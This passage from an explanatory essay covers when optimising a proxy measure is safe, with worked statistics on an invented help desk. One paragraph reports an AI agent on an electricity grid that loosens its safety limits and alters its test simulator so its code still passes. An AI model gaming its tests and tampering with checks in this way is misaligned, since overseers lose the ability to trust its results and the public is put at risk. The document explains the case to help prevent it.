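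These enormous figures depend on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The researchers also consider groups of similar outcomes with the same value and argue that grouping doesn't help much, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If a group is as broad as "the power stays on and nobody touches the safety settings", a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it, so p would be close to 1 and a safe proxy would need only a few bits of information. The amount of information needed therefore depends mostly on how well the agent can generalise, which the model does not specify.

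They also prove a positive result for an agent that maximises λ times the proxy minus the KL divergence from the harmless policies. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy and some λ do better than the harmless baseline, as long as some of the harmless policies are sometimes better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

When the optimisation pressure λ is close to zero, the expected value of the true goal V changes with λ at a rate close to the covariance of V and the proxy U under the baseline. So if U and V are positively correlated under the baseline, optimising U lightly enough will increase V on average.

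But "light enough" may be too light to be useful. Suppose the exploit in the earlier example, which occurs once in a million outputs, now has a true value of −10. Then V improves only while λ is below about 0.006, and by at most about 0.003 standard deviations. Under Goldilocks' Law, a useful limit exists for some proxy, but not necessarily for the one a team already has.

### What staying close rules out

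The main objection to all these methods is that they help only when the baseline is already good. If nine out of ten hospitals discharge patients too early, a rule that stays close to usual practice will keep discharging patients too early. In the pandemic simulation, the best policy that stayed close to the baseline improved on it by only 2.0 points, compared with 9.6 for the policy trained on V itself.

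The same bound limits both harm and benefit, since V can neither rise nor fall by more than √χ² baseline standard deviations. With a χ² of 4, the best possible improvement is two standard deviations, even for a perfect proxy. This may be plenty if the baseline's results vary widely, since the methods then only have to make its better results more common. If the results are all about equally poor, selecting among them can improve V very little.

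A treatment that no doctor has ever tried has a baseline probability of zero, so χ² is infinite for any policy that might choose it, and a quantilizer never will. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* points out that the promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A guarantee based on what people already do can't cover that kind of result.

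A team can move the limit outwards in stages. At each stage, it optimises a little, has experts assess the new behaviour, measures the correlation again, and uses the new behaviour as the next baseline. Five rounds of choosing from the top half with the same proxy are equivalent to choosing once from the top 1/32, so the guarantee gets no stronger without new measurements of V. With new measurements, the team can optimise further than one round would allow, but it needs experts to assess the behaviour every time.

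The objection is therefore strongest for research and for problems where current practice is failing. It is weaker for routine work, such as answering customers or fixing ordinary software faults, where people already do the job well some of the time and the aim is to do so more often.

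## Making the decision: a worked case

Researchers have proposed several criteria for deciding whether a proxy is safe to optimise. The criteria differ in their assumptions, the measurements they need and the standard of safety they secure. In the table, "beats the start" means V ends above its baseline value, and "stops in time" means optimisation ends before V declines.

| Criterion | What it assumes | What somebody must measure | What it secures |
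|---|---|---|---|
| No option has a higher U but a lower V than another | The list of options is complete | The ranking of every option by V | V never falls as U rises |
| A proof that no candidate is unsafe | We understand the search, the measure and the candidates | Nothing beyond the proof | Worst case tolerable |
| Past experiments in which raising U raised V | New changes resemble the old ones | V in at least a few long experiments | Beats the start, on average |
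| Light-tailed errors | The errors are independent of V | Errors among the top scorers | Beats the start and stops in time, on average |
| Early stopping based on the angle θ | The upper limit on θ is correct | θ, and the distance moved at each step | Stops in time |
| The χ² bound | The baseline occasionally does everything the new behaviour does | The correlation under the baseline, χ² and the gain in U | Beats the start |
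| Choosing at random from the top fraction q | U never underrates an option | The baseline's average hidden cost | A limit on the expected cost |
| Watching V and stopping when it falls | Harm shows early and somebody can undo it | Whether V is rising or falling | Stops soon after the peak |

The most powerful criteria are hard to use, because they require a ranking of every option by V or a proof that covers every candidate. In an online discussion of the early-stopping rule, Karwowski and colleagues called many of the numbers in the rule "quite hard to approximate". Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, found that the right amount of optimisation is "very sensitive" to the distribution of errors, which few teams know.

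Most teams will therefore have to rely on past experiments, the χ² bound and watching V. These work best together because experiments show whether raising U raises V at all, the bound shows how far the existing evidence applies, and watching V can reveal mistakes in the other two.

### The procedure

1. Look for a way to avoid optimising. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, a forum essay on precautions, notes that simply telling a system what to do often brings many of the same benefits.
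2. List the harms that nobody could undo, and remove the options that could cause them.
3. Find out from experiments whether raising U raises V.
4. Imagine each important thing that U leaves out at its worst level. If the result would be worse than today, set a minimum for that thing or a limit on U.
5. Look for ways to raise U without raising V, and close them.
6. Have experts assess V for some of the options with the highest U.
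7. Calculate how far the evidence reaches, and measure the winning option again on new cases.

A team can optimise the proxy U freely if it is sure that no option would be unacceptable, that nobody can raise U dishonestly, and that the choice affects the true goal V only through U. Choosing the cheapest of five suppliers of identical goods would meet these conditions.

It should optimise the proxy U within limits if experiments suggest that raising U raises the true goal V, and if somebody would notice any harm in time to undo it. Most useful proxies probably fall into this category.

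It should not optimise the proxy U if nobody has shown that raising U raises the true goal V, or if the optimiser could still cause irreversible harm. This decision may be temporary, because a single experiment can sometimes provide the missing evidence.

### An invented help desk

Suppose a software company's help desk handles 2,000 chats a day. For each kind of problem, an automated system picks at random from several approved replies, using some more often than others. Customers rate each chat from one to five stars when it ends. The company cares whether problems stay solved, and 70% are still solved after 30 days. The team wants to raise the ratings by changing how often the system uses each reply.

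Here U is a reply's average rating, and V is the share of problems still solved 30 days after the system used that reply. The company has to phone customers to measure V. Counting repeat contacts would be cheaper, but it would miss customers who have given up and don't get in touch again.

The random choice of replies makes the causal check easier, because differences in V between replies to the same kind of problem are mostly due to the replies. The team calculates ratings from one half of the customers and solved problems from the other half, so that a few easy-going customers can't raise both figures for the same reply. It finds a correlation of 0.6 between U and V.

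The system can't write new replies or alter the ratings, which rules out many kinds of gaming. But one approved reply promises that a specialist will call within two days. Customers like hearing this at the end of a chat, whether or not anybody calls. Always using the highest-rated reply would therefore be risky, so the team considers two limited changes. The standard deviation across replies is 0.4 stars for U and 13 percentage points for V.

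| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in U, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| χ² | 0.3 | 2 |
| Guaranteed gain in V | 0.10 (1.3 points) | None; V could fall by 0.39 (5 points) |
| Gain in V if ratings predict it as well as before | 0.30 (3.9 points) | 0.54 (7 points) |
| Smallest correlation that guarantees a gain | 0.41 | 0.77 |

For change A, the χ² bound gives

$$\frac{0.5-\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)\times 0.3}}{0.6}\approx 0.10.$$

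The guarantee holds despite a fairly large error in the correlation, but only a small one in the gain in U, which must be at least 0.44. Change A was the best of 20 versions in a first test and seemed to raise U by 0.7. That figure had to be too high, because with a χ² of 0.3 no change can raise U by more than √0.3, or about 0.55. The team tested Change A again on new customers and used that result, 0.5.

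Change B moves much further from current practice. It would use the reply that promises a call in 10% of chats, up from 1%, which alone adds about 0.8 to χ². Without that increase, χ² would be about 1.2, and U would still have to gain 0.88 to guarantee any improvement in V.

B may well be the better change, even without a guarantee. The team can adopt A and keep checking it, but should give B to only some customers until it has measured V.

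### How many customers to phone

The bound allows B to reduce the share of solved problems from 70% to 65%, so the audit should be able to detect a fall of that size. The team compares customers who receive the new replies with a control group who receive the old ones. For a test at 5% significance with 80% power, each group needs about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

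cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 70% and 65%, this comes to about 1,370. The 5% is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 80% is the chance of detecting a fall to 65% if it has really happened.

| Fall to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% to 68% | 8,390 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,300 |

Detecting a smaller fall takes many more cases, so the team has to decide in advance how large a fall it could tolerate missing. If only half of the customers answer the phone, it must call about 2,740 in each group. It should also check that the people who answer are similar in the two groups.

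A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that B is harmless. Even if the audit finds exactly the same share in both groups, the true difference could still be up to about 3.5 points in either direction. An unchanged average can also hide serious harm to a minority. If 10% of customers use a particular product, the audit will include about 137 of them per group, which is enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50% among them, but only if the team analyses them separately.

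If the team completes 100 calls a day for each group, it will also have to wait until day 44 for the results, because it needs two weeks of chats and then 30 days after the last one.

If the team repeats the audit every month with new customers, false alarms become a problem. Each audit has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a decline, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 26%. The team could confirm any decline with a second sample before abandoning the new replies for good. Meanwhile, it can return to the old replies, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

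### Stopping and revising the proxy

In what Neth calls "chill optimization", we build the best proxy we can and optimise it until V starts to fall. Then we stop, look for a better proxy and start again. We only need to know whether V is rising or falling, not by how much. The method may never reach the best possible result, and V may fall from the first step, but the losses stay small if we notice quickly.

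Neth mainly objects that we often won't notice. V may depend on things nobody can measure, and the effects of optimisation may take a long time to appear. V may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while optimising the proxy is still helping.

The help desk's control group accounts for causes unrelated to the new replies. If a faulty software update makes every problem harder to solve, V falls in both groups, and the gap between them still shows the effect of the new replies. But a control group doesn't shorten the 44-day wait. Neth also warns that an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy. The team should therefore agree on a stopping rule beforehand, since managers who have watched ratings rise for six weeks may be reluctant to give up the higher ratings.

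Requiring good results on several proxies can also help. The help desk could track repeat contacts and chat length as well as ratings. Neth objects that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure. A customer who gives up after a short, friendly chat may leave a good rating and never contact the help desk again, so all three measures would look good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a more ambitious method, in which people regularly change which features the proxy counts. They define a feature's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in that feature, divided by the resources the increase uses. At each stage, the proxy counts only the most and the least sensitive features, and the optimiser holds all the others constant. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best attainable state.

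In the paper's content website example, the feature with the lowest value is always the most sensitive, because raising it uses the fewest resources. From the same starting values as before, optimising four proxies in succession is enough to reach the best attainable state.

| Features the proxy counts | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
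| Revenue and well-being | 5.48 | 2 | 6 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and diversity | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

With the fixed proxy, V ended at about 14.1. But the first stage here requires measuring well-being, which is the hardest of the four features to measure. Neth objects that anyone who can measure every feature, and how much each one matters, has little need for a proxy.

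Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a less demanding version, which repeats the early steps they proved safe. The proxy always counts the most sensitive features, and people revise it before the optimiser moves too far for the guarantee to hold. Gains are no longer guaranteed when the most sensitive uncounted feature matters as much as the counted ones.

The limit on speed is useful even to teams that can't measure sensitivities. If the help desk adjusted its replies every week, it would make six more changes before it learned whether the first had worked. It should either wait for the result of each change or keep the combined changes small enough for the χ² bound to cover them.

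Suppose the audit shows that B reduced the share of solved problems because the specialists often failed to call. The team could then ask for ratings three days after the chat instead of at the end. The later ratings might be a much better proxy, but the correlation of 0.6 was measured with the old ratings, so the team would have to measure the correlation again with the new ones.

### When stopping comes too late

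Suppose one of the approved replies tells customers to reset their device, and in one chat in 10,000 this erases files they can't recover. An audit of 1,370 chats has only about a 13% chance of including such a case. Even if it did, the share of solved problems would hardly change. Yet with 2,000 chats a day, an average of one customer every five days would lose their files.

Watching V won't prevent this, so before optimisation begins, somebody has to remove the reply or require a person to approve each use. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* recommends listing the options known to be safe as well as those known to be dangerous. The list of safe options can start very short, and people can extend it later. For example, the options a thermostat evaluates shouldn't include lighting a small fire in its owner's home. The essay also advises checking the outputs by hand, in case the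 list contains a mistake.

The essay borrows a test from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. The test is whether the system's program would cause a disaster if the system suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it considered. If it would, only the system's limited knowledge and power are keeping people safe. A system that could do anything to raise ratings would fail, since it could bribe or threaten customers, but one that can only choose among harmless replies would pass.

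*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more serious example, in which an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes the tests. The number of outages falls, and everything may look fine until a catastrophic blackout.

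Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that designers can usually correct a reward once they have identified a failure, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Correcting them one at a time is reasonable for a help desk, where most failures mean that a customer needs a second chat. On the grid, the first failure anyone notices may be a blackout. The operator should therefore keep the safety limits and the simulator out of the agent's reach. If that isn't possible, the operator shouldn't let the agent optimise the number of outages.

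The researchers also suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it works, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### What caution costs

Precautions can also do harm by delaying or preventing improvements. Suppose the help desk tries change B on 200 chats a day and leaves the other 1,800 on the old replies. It could instead use B for 1,800 and keep 200 as the control group. Under either plan, the help desk can judge B on day 44, but by then the second plan has used B in 70,400 more chats.

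The cautious plan misses the chance to solve about 4,900 problems if B raises the share of solved problems by 7 points, and prevents about 3,500 failures if B lowers it by 5 points. If those are the only two possibilities and every problem counts equally, the bolder plan is better on average when B has more than a 42% chance of working. The case for caution is stronger if the company considers a loss worse than a missed gain. If each additional failure matters three times as much as each additional success, the threshold rises to 68%.

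In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that optimising a doubtful proxy without restraint is sometimes the best policy. He imagines a robot on a row of three squares that can stay where it is or move one square per turn. Its goal is either to spend as many turns as possible on the left square or to do the same on the right, earning a point for each turn there. The robot considers the first goal 50.1% likely and the second 49.9% likely, and has no way to learn more. Its best policy is to go to the left square and stay there forever.

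A tiny difference in probability makes the robot ignore the second goal completely, which looks like a typical case of over-optimisation. But Armstrong points out that someone who held the second goal would have agreed to the policy before knowing which goal would turn out to be more likely, because moving back and forth would waste turns on the empty square.

The argument is correct for an agent that cares only about the average, but the alternative needn't be that wasteful. Suppose the robot starts on the left and has 1,000 turns. Staying there earns 501 points on average, with a 49.9% chance of earning nothing. Crossing over once, halfway through, earns 499.5 on average and at least 499 under either goal. Anyone who cares about the worst case should accept an average 1.5 points lower in exchange for that minimum.

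Armstrong says we fear such extreme policies because our real goals usually have diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship but no fun isn't as good as one with both. If the robot's rewards shrink even slightly with each turn on the same square, and later turns count for a little less, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares.

He concludes that we needn't worry too much about Goodhart's law if four conditions hold. The optimiser must weigh the possible goals by their probability, instead of pursuing only the likeliest. The true goal must be among them, and its probability must not be unfairly low. The goals must be on comparable scales, so that one doesn't dominate just because it is easy to score highly on. And the optimiser must account for diminishing returns.

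Armstrong thinks the condition on the true goal's probability is the hardest to meet. What people want is complicated, so a learning method that favours simple explanations may assign it a very low probability. The help desk's ratings don't meet this condition at all, because a system that maximises them gives no weight to whether problems stay solved.

In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that Armstrong assumes nobody can learn more about the true goal. If they can, treating the current best guess as final is almost always worse. The help desk can learn a lot from a few thousand phone calls, so it has good reason to wait 44 days. If it couldn't measure V at all, waiting would give up the possible gain without making the decision easier.
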